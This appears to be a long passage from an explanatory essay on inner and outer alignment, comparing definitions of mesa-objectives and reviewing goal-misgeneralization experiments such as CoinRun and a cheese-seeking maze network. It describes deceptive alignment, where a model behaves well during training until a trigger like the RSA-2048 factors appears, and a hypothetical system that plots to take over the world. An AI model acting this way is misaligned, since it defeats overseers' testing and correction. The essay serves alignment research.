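The loose definition avoids the type problem because the outer objective already scores behaviour, so nobody has to find an evaluator or translate its scores. Developers can run the agent in a maze and see whether it earns the reward, but they learn this only for the mazes they try.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this limitation precise. They write a true goal and a proxy goal as reward functions and compare which policies are best for each. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left-hand corner of a maze, and the proxy is "go to the corner". A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than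 C below the maximum.

The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently. In a non-distinguishing maze, training never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Whether training would penalise an agent for pursuing the true goal doesn't affect the relevant danger.

Suppose a share α of the training mazes are C-distinguishing, a larger share β are C-distinguishing after deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing in both cases. Training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose also that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that, after deployment, is optimal for the proxy but falls short of the best true reward by more than βC.

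For the red-door agent, suppose that 2% of the training mazes have a blue door and a red crate, and that training stops within 0.02 of the best score. An agent that always goes for red things scores 0.98, so training can stop there. If 90% of the mazes after deployment have a blue door and a red crate, its score falls to 0.10. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it doesn't account for which policies training tends to find.

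Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore recommend a different outer objective, which is to minimise the agent's *regret* on mazes that an adversary chooses to maximise it. Regret is the amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the best possible. If the agent ignores blue doors, for example, the adversary chooses mazes that contain them. They prove that a policy within ε of the best by this criterion is also within ε of the best true reward on any mix of mazes available to the adversary. In experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than training on a fixed mix, though they sometimes still failed. The method requires a reliable reward in unusual mazes, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed in practice.

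Sometimes there is no fact about what the reward would be in a new situation. Suppose the red-door agent had learned from people who watched each run and pressed a button if they liked it. No blue door appeared during training, so nobody decided whether to press the button for one. They would probably have pressed it, but in a situation very unlike the training mazes, whether they would press it might depend on who was watching and what they knew. In the comments under his essay, Hubinger concedes that the original reward function "might not really be well-defined over the whole world", and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down.

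The same problem affects the first definition in Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment*. It applies when developers put a trained policy into a new environment without retraining it. If the policy is incompetent there, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it behaves competently and as desired, it is aligned. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the case is an outer alignment failure when the original reward function gives that behaviour high reward, and an inner one when it gives low reward. Ngo thinks this works when the environments are similar, such as playing Go against a program and then against a person. With a larger change, such as going from a simulation to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, which makes the two kinds of failure harder to distinguish.

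The strict definition does not remove this problem, because the outer objective is just as undefined. But someone who knows what the evaluator scores can at least predict what the network will aim for in a maze nobody has tried.

### Three meanings of "inner alignment"

Researchers have used the term "inner alignment" in at least three ways, so they can disagree about a failure even when they know exactly what happened.

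- The *objective-focused* use is Hubinger's. Inner alignment is a relation between a mesa-objective and the outer objective, so it applies only to mesa-optimizers. If a model without an internal search behaves as though it had the wrong goal, Hubinger says that it lacks *objective robustness*.
- The *generalisation-focused* use is that of the researcher Rohin Shah. Outer alignment concerns good behaviour in the training situations, and inner alignment concerns whether the model generalises acceptably to other situations, whatever its internal workings.
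- The *optimisation-focused* use comes from the researcher John Wentworth. If the outer objective is right, inner alignment can fail only because training did not fully optimise it.

Rauno Arike compares the three uses through the example of a maze, where the designers want an agent to find the exit and reward it for doing so. In training, the cell to the left of the exit is green, and some mazes have other green cells. The agent learns to find a green cell, step to the right, and look for another green cell if it isn't outside. Arike assumes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer and varies what happens next.

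| Situation | Objective-focused | Generalisation-focused | Optimisation-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new maze has a green cell beside the exit | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Some new mazes lack it, though no training maze did | inner failure | inner failure | not an inner failure |
| Some mazes lack it both in training and afterwards, and the developers stopped training early | inner failure | unclear | inner failure |

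In the second situation, the agent searches for ever in some mazes. Hubinger would blame a mesa-objective that differs from the outer objective, and Shah would blame bad generalisation. Wentworth would reply that the agent did as well as possible in training, so better optimisation on the same mazes could not have corrected it. In the third situation, better optimisation would have helped, because an agent that did not need the green cell would have scored higher.

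Shah's use is hard to apply to the third situation because nothing has changed between training and deployment. A comment that divides the problem as Shah does gives two possible definitions of outer alignment. Under the first, the reward must *encourage* good behaviour in training. It did so here, so the agent's bad behaviour after deployment is an inner failure. Under the second, the model must *behave* well in training. This model didn't, so the failure is an outer one.

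Wentworth's essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* derives his position from the policy with the highest expected reward in training:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr].$$

Suppose training produces a policy with bad results. If the policy is optimal in this sense, the outer objective is at fault, because an optimal policy can be bad. If it isn't optimal, training failed to optimise fully. Even when a model behaves well in training only because it is waiting for deployment, Wentworth counts the failure as an outer one if the model earns the highest possible reward in training.

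Wentworth applies the same reasoning to evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce anyone's reproductive fitness before birth control existed, so he calls its use an outer failure. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted a little effort, which more thorough selection would have removed, so he calls it an inner failure. This is awkward because the same desires in the same people produce both kinds of failure. His clearest case of an inner failure is a gene variant that biases which of a parent's genes go to the offspring. Such a variant can spread even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit, because it exploits a weakness in the selection process.

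Ngo objects in the comments that deployment always differs from training, so under this definition practically every failure after deployment counts as an outer failure. He adds that most plausible dangers involve an AI gaining access to capabilities it didn't have in training. Wentworth answers that training doesn't have to match deployment, as long as the system is robust to the changes that matter. Hubinger says that his own definition of outer alignment took the expectation over everything the model would encounter, including after training.

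Wentworth's argument is valid, but it depends on taking the average over the training mazes alone. If the average covers all the mazes the agent will ever enter, the policy that looks for green cells is no longer optimal, and nothing is wrong with the reward. The two sides disagree about the distribution D, which also determined whether the red evaluator matched u\*. In a later update, Wentworth accepts that his opponents' definitions are reasonable and restates his claim to say that a system is aligned if its outer objective is right, it makes no generalisation errors and training fully optimises it. He still maintains that mesa-optimizers are a separate problem only to the extent that they exploit weaknesses in the training process.

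### Causes, goals and continued training

*Outer vs inner misalignment* also gives definitions that do not depend on how anyone would score the new situation. One classifies failures by their cause. Rewards that the policy never received cannot have shaped it, so Ngo considers only the rewards it did receive and its *inductive biases*, the factors that make it generalise in one way rather than another. A failure is outer if correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, and inner if even large changes to the rewards would not have helped.

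The red-door agent is an inner failure by this test. The reward was correct in every training maze, and since all the doors were red, adjusting the reward for reaching them could not have taught the agent that colour was irrelevant, whereas training it in different mazes would have. However, the test is about rewards, so it is not obvious how it applies to a bad choice of training mazes, which Wentworth would count as part of the outer objective. Ngo also acknowledges that both causes contribute to everything a policy does, so the classification is rough.

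He prefers to define a *goal* as a policy's internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. A *final* goal keeps this correlation after controlling for other features, while an *instrumental* goal largely loses it. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

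This definition falls between the strict and the loose one. It requires something like an evaluator, though the policy may calculate values only implicitly, and it does not explicitly require a search. To apply it to the red-door agent, researchers would look for representations of "reached something red" and "reached a door" and check which one the agent's value estimates follow. They would need a maze with a blue door or a red crate, since the two features always coincide in training. The definition relies on correlation, so it could count a value estimate that doesn't affect what the policy does.

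Ngo's last definition covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If a little feedback would have changed the system's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe, he blames the choice of rewards during deployment and calls the case an *online outer alignment failure*. If its goals resist feedback, the cause is something else, perhaps earlier rewards or a strong inductive bias. He sees no need for an exact boundary between goals that take 10 training steps to change and goals that take 100,000, because he is concerned with how much harm the system can do in the meantime.

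### Shah's quiz

Rohin Shah tested how consistently researchers apply these labels by giving two scenarios to more than ten people who work full-time on alignment. In the first, an AI system writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Human programmers check each one, and if it is useful, they merge it and the system gets a reward. They make no mistakes during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements.

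The second scenario is the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the group called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second one inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds details that the first one allows. If those details make the failure clearly an inner one, the first scenario should at least be ambiguous. The quiz was small and informal, and Shah reports that people changed their minds fairly quickly after discussing it, so it is better evidence of first reactions than of considered views.

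Shah suspects that people respond to how the story is told. A description of the training process sounds like outer misalignment, while a description of the system's thoughts, especially deceptive ones, sounds like inner misalignment. Most serious failures involve both a training process and a system that reasons its way to a bad action, so which one the description emphasizes is a poor basis for classifying them. He doubts that people simply thought the added detail was unlikely, though one reader said this was close to their own reasoning and that they found the first scenario ambiguous but probably an outer failure.

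The scenarios don't specify the outer objective either. If it is how well a pull request provides the requested feature, the farms score low and the failure is inner. If it is the probability that a human merges the request, the farms score very high and the failure is outer. The two descriptions gave the same rewards throughout training, much as "door" and "red" did in the maze. Shah shows that the classification also depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback only has to reward good outputs, both scenarios are inner failures. If it must also withhold reward from good outputs produced for bad reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded a deceptive system.

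*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes some of the confusion to narrow tasks. For example, a system rewarded for correct answers ends up kidnapping people to make them ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged this, which suggests that the reward was incomplete. But it seems unreasonable to expect a reward for answering questions to mention kidnapping, which suggests that the system generalised badly from a correct reward. The essay proposes deciding in advance what the reward function has to cover and what the training process has to ensure.

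A comment under that essay separates two further meanings of "outer" and "inner". The terms can name threats, with "outer" for disasters that come from bad reward signals and "inner" for disasters that happen whether or not the reward is bad. They can also name the two halves of a plan, in which developers first find a good enough reward and then make sure the system tries to maximise it. Developers may be able to deal with a threat without completing the corresponding half of the plan. *AI control*, for example, aims to prevent harm from a system with the wrong objective without first giving it the right one.

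Shah thinks some failures are easy to label, such as when a game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, instead of going to the coin. For most others, he would drop the words "inner" and "outer" and talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of training situations and what the model knows that its overseers don't. In these terms, the problem with the red-door agent is that every door in training was red, and its developers can correct that without deciding whether the misalignment was inner or outer.

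## What each definition gains and loses

The choice of definition affects what the developers of the red-door agent should do next. They want to know where the agent will go in new mazes and, if it will go to red crates, how to change that. If an inner objective consists of an evaluator and a search, they should look for both inside the network, but if it is whatever the agent's behaviour works towards, they should run more experiments.

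### Finding and editing the evaluator

The first argument for the strict definition is that researchers could find an evaluator, read it and edit it. On AXRP, Hubinger argued that a network that searches must somewhere generate options, store them and narrow them down. He expected the objective to exist as some combination of neurons, and was optimistic that researchers would eventually be able to extract it. He did not expect the search to sit in a neat module, since a single neuron may help to represent several concepts.

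John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) goes further and proposes replacing the objective. He assumes that researchers have excellent tools for looking inside networks. He also assumes that the network has a concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and contains a general-purpose search that can work towards many different targets. Researchers would then find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". In the red-door agent, they would disconnect "red" from the search and connect "door".

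If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the mesa-objective themselves instead of hoping that training produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects developers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search is only partly formed.

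Each of the three steps could fail. *The pointer resolution problem*, a later essay, objects that even if a network has concepts of the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy. "What the user intends" is a harder case than "door".

Finding the search is no use if researchers misread it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, imagined a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" actually minimises. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who saw only the names would conclude that it looks for the longest. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective is the opposite of what the names suggest, and that researchers need tools that show what each part does. A probe that finds "red" in the agent's network is like a variable name in that it doesn't show whether the network seeks red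 things or avoids them.

A less obvious problem with the third step is that the edited program could have the right goal but pursue it badly. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

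In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth argues that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. One can often generate them by *relaxation*, ignoring some constraints to get an easier problem. In a maze, for example, the shortest route would be a straight line if there were no walls, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to the real maze, whatever the destination. If the red-door agent navigates like this, it could keep its skill after the edit, but if training has tuned it closely to red things, it will have the same trouble as Stockfish.

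A capable system might also call the same search many times for different subproblems, and giving every call the same target would severely impair the system. Wentworth would change only the target of the outermost call, which sets the overall task. His critic accepted that this might work in a system built that way, but still expected trained systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search. The critic also doubted that anybody could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, though he granted that most people spend most of their time acting on ready-made answers.

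### Reasoning about training

A second argument for the strict definition is that it lets researchers ask when training would produce an inner objective. When several networks behave identically on the training data, inductive biases determine which one training produces, and on Hubinger's account these biases act on a network's internals. Estimating how often training will produce an optimiser therefore requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside and, in particular, how simple it is. The loose definition requires only that a network be "well described as an optimiser", so it doesn't identify any internal property to measure.

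Filan objected on AXRP that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers know much less about the internals. He suggested that it might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves as if it pursued the outer objective. Hubinger agreed that training is mostly about behaviour, but answered that an agent that wants doors and one that wants red things can behave the same way in training, so the inductive biases have to determine which one training produces.

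He seems right about this, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict which way the tie will break. When Filan asked by what measure optimisers are simple, such as the size of a network's weights or its number of layers, Hubinger said he didn't know. The strict definition lets us state a question about training precisely, but at least in 2021 it didn't come with a method for answering it.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

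The third argument matters most to developers. Hubinger and colleagues expect that when circumstances change, a mesa-optimizer will pursue its mesa-objective more reliably than the outer objective, because it computes its behaviour from the mesa-objective. Suppose the red-door agent is in a maze with ladders and drawbridges, which it has never seen before. If it has a red evaluator and can work out what ladders do, it should climb one to reach a red crate. An agent with a set of reflexes might do nothing useful with the ladder. Knowing only that an agent usually ends up at red things would not help us predict which of these it will do.

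However, the prediction also assumes that the agent's world model is accurate, that its search is good enough to find the route, and that the search controls what the agent does in that situation. A bigger problem is that the evaluator is itself a learned function. Training shaped it using red doors, and nobody has checked how it scores an orange crate or a red door in dim light. Researchers who have found the evaluator must still predict how it will generalise. This is the same kind of problem as predicting how the whole agent will generalise, but it is easier because there is only one function to study.

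### Covering systems without an evaluator

The loose definition is based on the observation that a system can be effective, and therefore dangerous, without an evaluator. On AXRP, Hubinger himself gave the example of OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at about a professional level. He guessed that they were a "grab bag of heuristics" with little search and no very coherent mesa-objective. They still plainly behaved as if they were trying to win, and they beat their opponents. Hubinger also said that mesa-optimizers may not include every kind of model that people should be concerned about.

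Filan gave the extreme example of a table that lists everything a dangerous optimiser would do. The table is just as dangerous as the optimiser, although it only looks up its moves. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce such a table, because training favours simple functions that generalise, and the table would have to contain the results of complex optimisation in advance, including results for situations outside training. This answers the table example but works less well for OpenAI Five, since heuristics can take up far less room than a full table and still cover many situations.

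How much harm heuristics can do in unfamiliar situations depends on how unfamiliar the situations are. A defender of the strict definition could say that heuristics will fail there and so do little harm. But heuristics that work in thousands of mazes may also work in the next thousand, and if they lead the model to red crates, they will keep leading it there.

### Testing by experiment

Researchers can also use the loose definition now, by moving the crate, painting the door blue and watching where the agent goes. The strict definition depends on whether a network really searches, which is harder to check. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered that he had no idea, because researchers could not see inside networks well enough to find out. He guessed that most did not search.

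Such experiments don't show which goal will govern the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The usual remedy is to test the agent in more varied situations, but this fails if the agent can recognise a test. Hubinger described how this might happen, in a scenario he and his co-authors call *deceptive alignment*. A model has its own objective, works out that it is in training, and behaves in the way training rewards so that its objective survives. It keeps doing this until it sees a sign that training is over.

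Hubinger's example of such a sign, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody had factorised at the time of the interview. The model could behave well until it sees the two factors. It can check them with a single multiplication, but the testers can't show them to it because they don't know them. Hubinger did not claim that the example was realistic, but it shows that a model may be able to recognise a situation that its testers can't create, in which case testing can't reveal what the model does there.

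Under the loose definition, the model still has a goal that the experiments have failed to identify, but the developers wanted to know the goal before the model acted on it.

A second objection to the loose definition concerns research inside networks. If a goal can take any form, a researcher with full access to the weights has nothing definite to look for, and she doesn't know which part to change or when she has looked long enough. The strict definition does better here, but "find the search" is also a fairly vague instruction because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, the meaning of "search" is unsettled.

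### False assurance

The most serious risk of the strict definition is that readers will misinterpret a negative result. If researchers examine an agent and find no evaluator, they may be correct to report that it has no inner objective in the strict sense. A reader could then conclude that the agent pursues nothing, which the evidence does not support.

The gap can be large, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 trained agents, 30 pursue red things by search, 30 pursue them by heuristics alone, and 40 pursue nothing in particular. An inspection method detects the evaluator in 24 of the 30 agents that search, and never reports one that isn't there. Of the 76 agents in which it finds no evaluator, 36 pursue red things, or 47%, compared with 60% of all agents before the inspection. With a perfect method, 70 agents would pass, and 30 of them, or 43%, would still pursue red things. Better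 tools help little because most of the agents that pursue red things undetected have no evaluator to find.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that a system with no retargetable search might not be very dangerous in the first place. Finding no such search would then be reassuring after all, but only if dangerous intelligence requires one, which he raises as a possibility and does not try to prove there.

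A positive result can mislead as well. If the agent uses the same search for many subproblems, researchers may find an evaluator that scores progress towards the next corridor and mistake it for the agent's overall objective. They may also find a harmless evaluator and conclude that the agent is harmless, when its worst behaviour comes from habits that bypass the evaluator. To avoid both mistakes, they would have to show how much of the agent's behaviour the evaluator controls.

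### The argument from compression

How much the strict definition leaves out depends on what training tends to produce. If capable networks nearly always search, it leaves out very little, but if they mostly use heuristics, it leaves out most of the systems that people worry about.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives the main argument that training favours search. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, but training is generally biased towards simple algorithms. A simple search algorithm can produce complicated behaviour because it works out the details of what to do instead of storing them.

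A search procedure can be much shorter than a table of answers. An 8-by-8 maze has 112 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells, so there are up to 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, arrangements of walls. A complete table would need an entry for each arrangement, but a path-finding procedure has the same length however many mazes it has to solve. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that even one maze could be enough to favour search, if the maze is long and the pressure towards short descriptions is strong. A route through 10,000 junctions with two exits each takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, to write down, and a programmer can write a general path-finder in less than that.

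On AXRP, Hubinger added that longer training may strengthen this effect. Networks sometimes get better on new data when training continues long after they fit the training data perfectly. One explanation is that the extra training finds a simpler network that fits equally well, and he argues that the simplest one is more likely to perform search.

### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov replies in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. He uses "search" for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long that program runs. Vendrov's extreme example is *bogosort*, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the sorting method with the shortest description,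 but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. Training a network is a different problem, because it looks for weights that give the best approximate answer within limits on computation and memory. Vendrov describes a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A network that searches uses some of that capacity on candidates it will reject, when it could have used it for better heuristics. He therefore thinks training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something for which people have no good intuitions.

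*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had already made part of this argument, predicting that a penalty on running time would work against mesa-optimizers. The dispute is over whether real training favours short descriptions or short running times more strongly. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent selects for short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to make up for the longer running time of search.

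Vendrov allows some exceptions. Randomised mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a network trained on them may well learn to search. This makes the red-door agent an unusually favourable case for the strict definition. Humans may be another exception. A genome has to specify a whole brain in a comparatively short string of DNA, so evolution selected for short descriptions, whereas present networks have no such bottleneck. Vendrov's argument also concerns only search, so training might still produce something that steers towards a goal by feedback, like a very elaborate thermostat.

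### Replies to Vendrov

Wentworth replies that Vendrov has shown only that *crude* search is inefficient. Wentworth defines search as a general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a method can use relaxation to generate heuristics, and it can break a problem into parts and call itself on each, instead of listing whole plans and scoring them. For instance, if the way to a door leads past a key, one routine can plan the route to the key and then the route from the key to the door. Because a network could store this routine once and use it for every subproblem, Wentworth expects the pressure towards compactness to favour it.

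Vendrov agreed that skilled human problem-solvers work roughly like this, evaluating perhaps a few dozen possibilities and relying on abstractions and analogies for the rest, but he would call that "not very search-like". His example of the least search-like extreme was Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations without trying out any solutions. Another reader complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to include every way of solving problems, even a lookup table. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

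Another reply is that training does favour behaviours with short descriptions. On this argument, many settings of the weights can produce the same simple behaviour, so simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights. Training starts from a random point in that space and is more likely to end up at one of them. Vendrov answered with a network that consists of a single square grid of numbers. In general, the shortest description of what such a network does is the list of its numbers, so the pressure towards short descriptions would be negligible. His example shows that the argument needs further assumptions about networks, though real networks may meet them.

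One critic pointed out that humans built steam engines without first breeding generations of better engine-builders, and doubted that a bundle of heuristics could do the same without a long period of trial and error. Vendrov gave more of the credit to language and imitation, through which people accumulate knowledge. The critic then wondered whether the two of them meant different things by "search", and Vendrov agreed that they probably did.

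Vendrov's argument limits how many candidates a network can evaluate, but the strict definition requires only two. A network that uses elaborate heuristics to come up with three good plans, and then compares them, saves little space by searching, so the compression argument gives little reason to expect it. The compression argument supports networks that rely mainly on search to find good plans, which are the kind Vendrov's argument counts against. Wentworth's efficient search avoids evaluating many candidates, but the more it works through constraints and subproblems, the less it may resemble the candidates and scores that researchers would look for.

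*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also points out that training might never produce a search algorithm, even one that would perform very well, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and a partial search algorithm may be useless. But the paper adds that a system that can save intermediate results has more time to compute, which makes search easier. Language models that write out their reasoning can exceed Vendrov's 50 steps this way.

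None of this settles whether training favours search, which probably depends on the task and the type of network. Settling it would not be enough to choose a definition, because, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. The guidance computer steers consistently towards its target without searching, and the man searches when he compares jobs even though his objective is inconsistent. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the strict definition may pick out the wrong systems even where researchers can apply it perfectly.

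### Detecting goals without requiring search

Some researchers have tried to define an objective without requiring search, while still identifying something specific to look for. Their 2023 research agenda defines an objective as the criterion that a system's action-selecting mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism may be a search, a set of heuristics or a mixture. A chess program's evaluation function counts as an objective, and so does the target temperature stored in a thermostat.

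They reason that an agent that reaches a crate in an unfamiliar maze without a wrong turn must use the crate's location to choose its path. That information must be somewhere in the agent's network, change from maze to maze, and affect the agent's moves. Researchers can therefore look for internal activity that tracks the location of a possible target and check whether the network uses it, without first deciding whether the agent compares candidates.

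This approach covers the guidance computer and many systems that run on heuristics. It also suggests a test: change the represented location and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. But that result would be only weak evidence that the crate is the agent's goal. An agent that *avoids* the crate also has to know where it is, and the agenda acknowledges that its early method cannot distinguish seeking the crate from avoiding it. Changing the represented locations of walls would also alter the agent's route, although walls are not its goal. The researchers had not yet found a property that separates an objective from everything else that an agent knows and uses.

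The method also has trouble with goals whose location is fixed. If an agent always heads for the top right-hand corner, its network need not hold any information about the target that changes between mazes. The goal may lie in how the weights turn any maze into a move, and a probe for locations would miss it.

### Turner's objection to matching objectives

Both definitions have so far been used to find out what a model pursues and compare it with what training rewarded. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), argues that developers should not aim to make the two match. He criticises a two-step strategy. Developers first write an objective that captures what they want so well that a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They then train an agent that cares only about that objective. Turner thinks that each step may be harder than the whole alignment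 problem, and that neither is necessary.

The problem with the first step is that a strong search selects for mistakes in the procedure that scores the plans. If the procedure wildly overrates one plan in 10,000, an agent that considers ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that is overrated. An agent that considers a million is almost certain to find one. Turner is 95% confident that every such procedure will have errors of this kind. He concludes that developers should build an agent that cares about diamonds rather than about evaluations of how many diamonds it makes.

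This distinction also shows that an agent can meet the strict definition without wanting high scores. A red evaluator scores outcomes such as standing at a red crate, and the agent uses the scores only to choose among them. Turner's warning still applies to any evaluator that makes mistakes, because the search will tend to select plans that the evaluator overrates.

He argues against the second step by returning to an idea from his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward works like a chisel, and adds that a chisel need not look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Similarly, the developers of the maze agent might give it small rewards for entering the right corridor. If the agent's objective ended up concerning only doors, it would differ from the reward, and the developers would have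 exactly the agent they wanted.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends is not trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry, though past rewards helped to form his loyalty. Turner argues that human values arose *because* people did not adopt their reward as their goal. He also expects trained systems to have many values, each of which influences decisions in certain contexts. For example, a system might learn to plan a route to a diamond whenever one is nearby. He thinks that if enough of these values favour people, the rest need not be perfect.

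Turner's argument shows that a gap between inner and outer objectives is not always a failure, but it is less successful as a replacement for the search for objectives. Turner says he has not yet described the internal motivations that would lead to good outcomes. Humans are only one example, and their brains are very different from present networks. Developers who accept his view would still have to find out what their agent values and when each value takes effect. A value that only triggers a habit would count as a goal only under the loose definition, while one that supplies scores to a search would count under both. A set of many context-dependent values would also be harder to read and edit than a single evaluator.

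| | Strict definition: an evaluator and a search | In between: a goal representation that the network uses | Loose definition: behaviour that works towards a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only systems that compare predicted outcomes. Omits those that run on heuristics alone. | Also many systems that use heuristics. May miss goals that never vary. | Any system whose behaviour works towards a goal, whatever the mechanism. |
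| Testability | Requires tools that can identify candidates, scores and their effect on the choice. | Requires probes and causal interventions. Hard to separate the goal from other knowledge. | Possible now by experiment, but only in situations that testers can create. |
| Prediction | Potentially good in new situations, if the evaluator generalises as expected and the search controls behaviour. | Shows what information guides the system, but not always whether it seeks or avoids the thing represented. | Good in situations like those tested. Weak where several goals fit the evidence. |
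| Means of intervention | Replace the evaluator or retarget the search. | Change the representation and see whether behaviour follows. | Change the rewards or the training situations, then test again. |

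## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Games are useful for studying inner objectives because experimenters can move the prize, rebuild the level or pick a position whose best move they know. Since 2021, researchers have gone from observing how game-playing networks behave to reading and changing their internal activity. To show that a network has an objective under the strict definition, they would need to find that it considers candidate actions, predicts their outcomes, uses an evaluator to score those outcomes, and chooses an action based on the scores.

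### CoinRun and its critic

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In the 2021 experiments reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still navigated skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, though it touched the coin slightly more often than an agent that could not see it would have.

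More varied training largely fixed this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

The experimenters also examined the agent's critic. Their training method produces an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic seems like a likely place to find an evaluator. On 950 images from different stages of the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

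If the actor chose its moves by the critic's estimates, it would stop at the end wall, where they were highest. The experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and every time it walked through and kept going right. The critic's estimates had helped to shape the actor during training, but they didn't control where it went afterwards. The critic therefore isn't an evaluator in the strict sense, even though anyone can read its scores.

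The permeable wall also made it possible to distinguish between two goals that fitted all the earlier behaviour, "reach the wall" and "move right". Under the loose definition, "move right" better describes what the agent pursues. Nobody looked inside the actor for candidates or predictions, so it is still unknown whether it contains some other evaluator that favours moving right.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

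*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another agent from the 2021 project. Its network has 3.5 million weights and receives an image of a maze containing a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

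Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the distances, the straight line from the dividing square to the cheese, improved the predictions even when the model already had the number of steps to the cheese. An agent that compared routes by their true length would have no reason to use a distance that ignores walls. Seeing cheese nearby may simply trigger pursuit, although an evaluator that used straight-line distance as a rough guide would produce the same pattern. Mini and colleagues are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

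About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. To check whether the network used them, they replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the dividing square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but other information in them also has some effect.

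A control with 11 randomly chosen channels supports this, though the effects are small. Replacing the cheese channels' values with those from a random maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes. When the values came from a maze with cheese in the same place, the change was 0.88%. For the random channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60% respectively.

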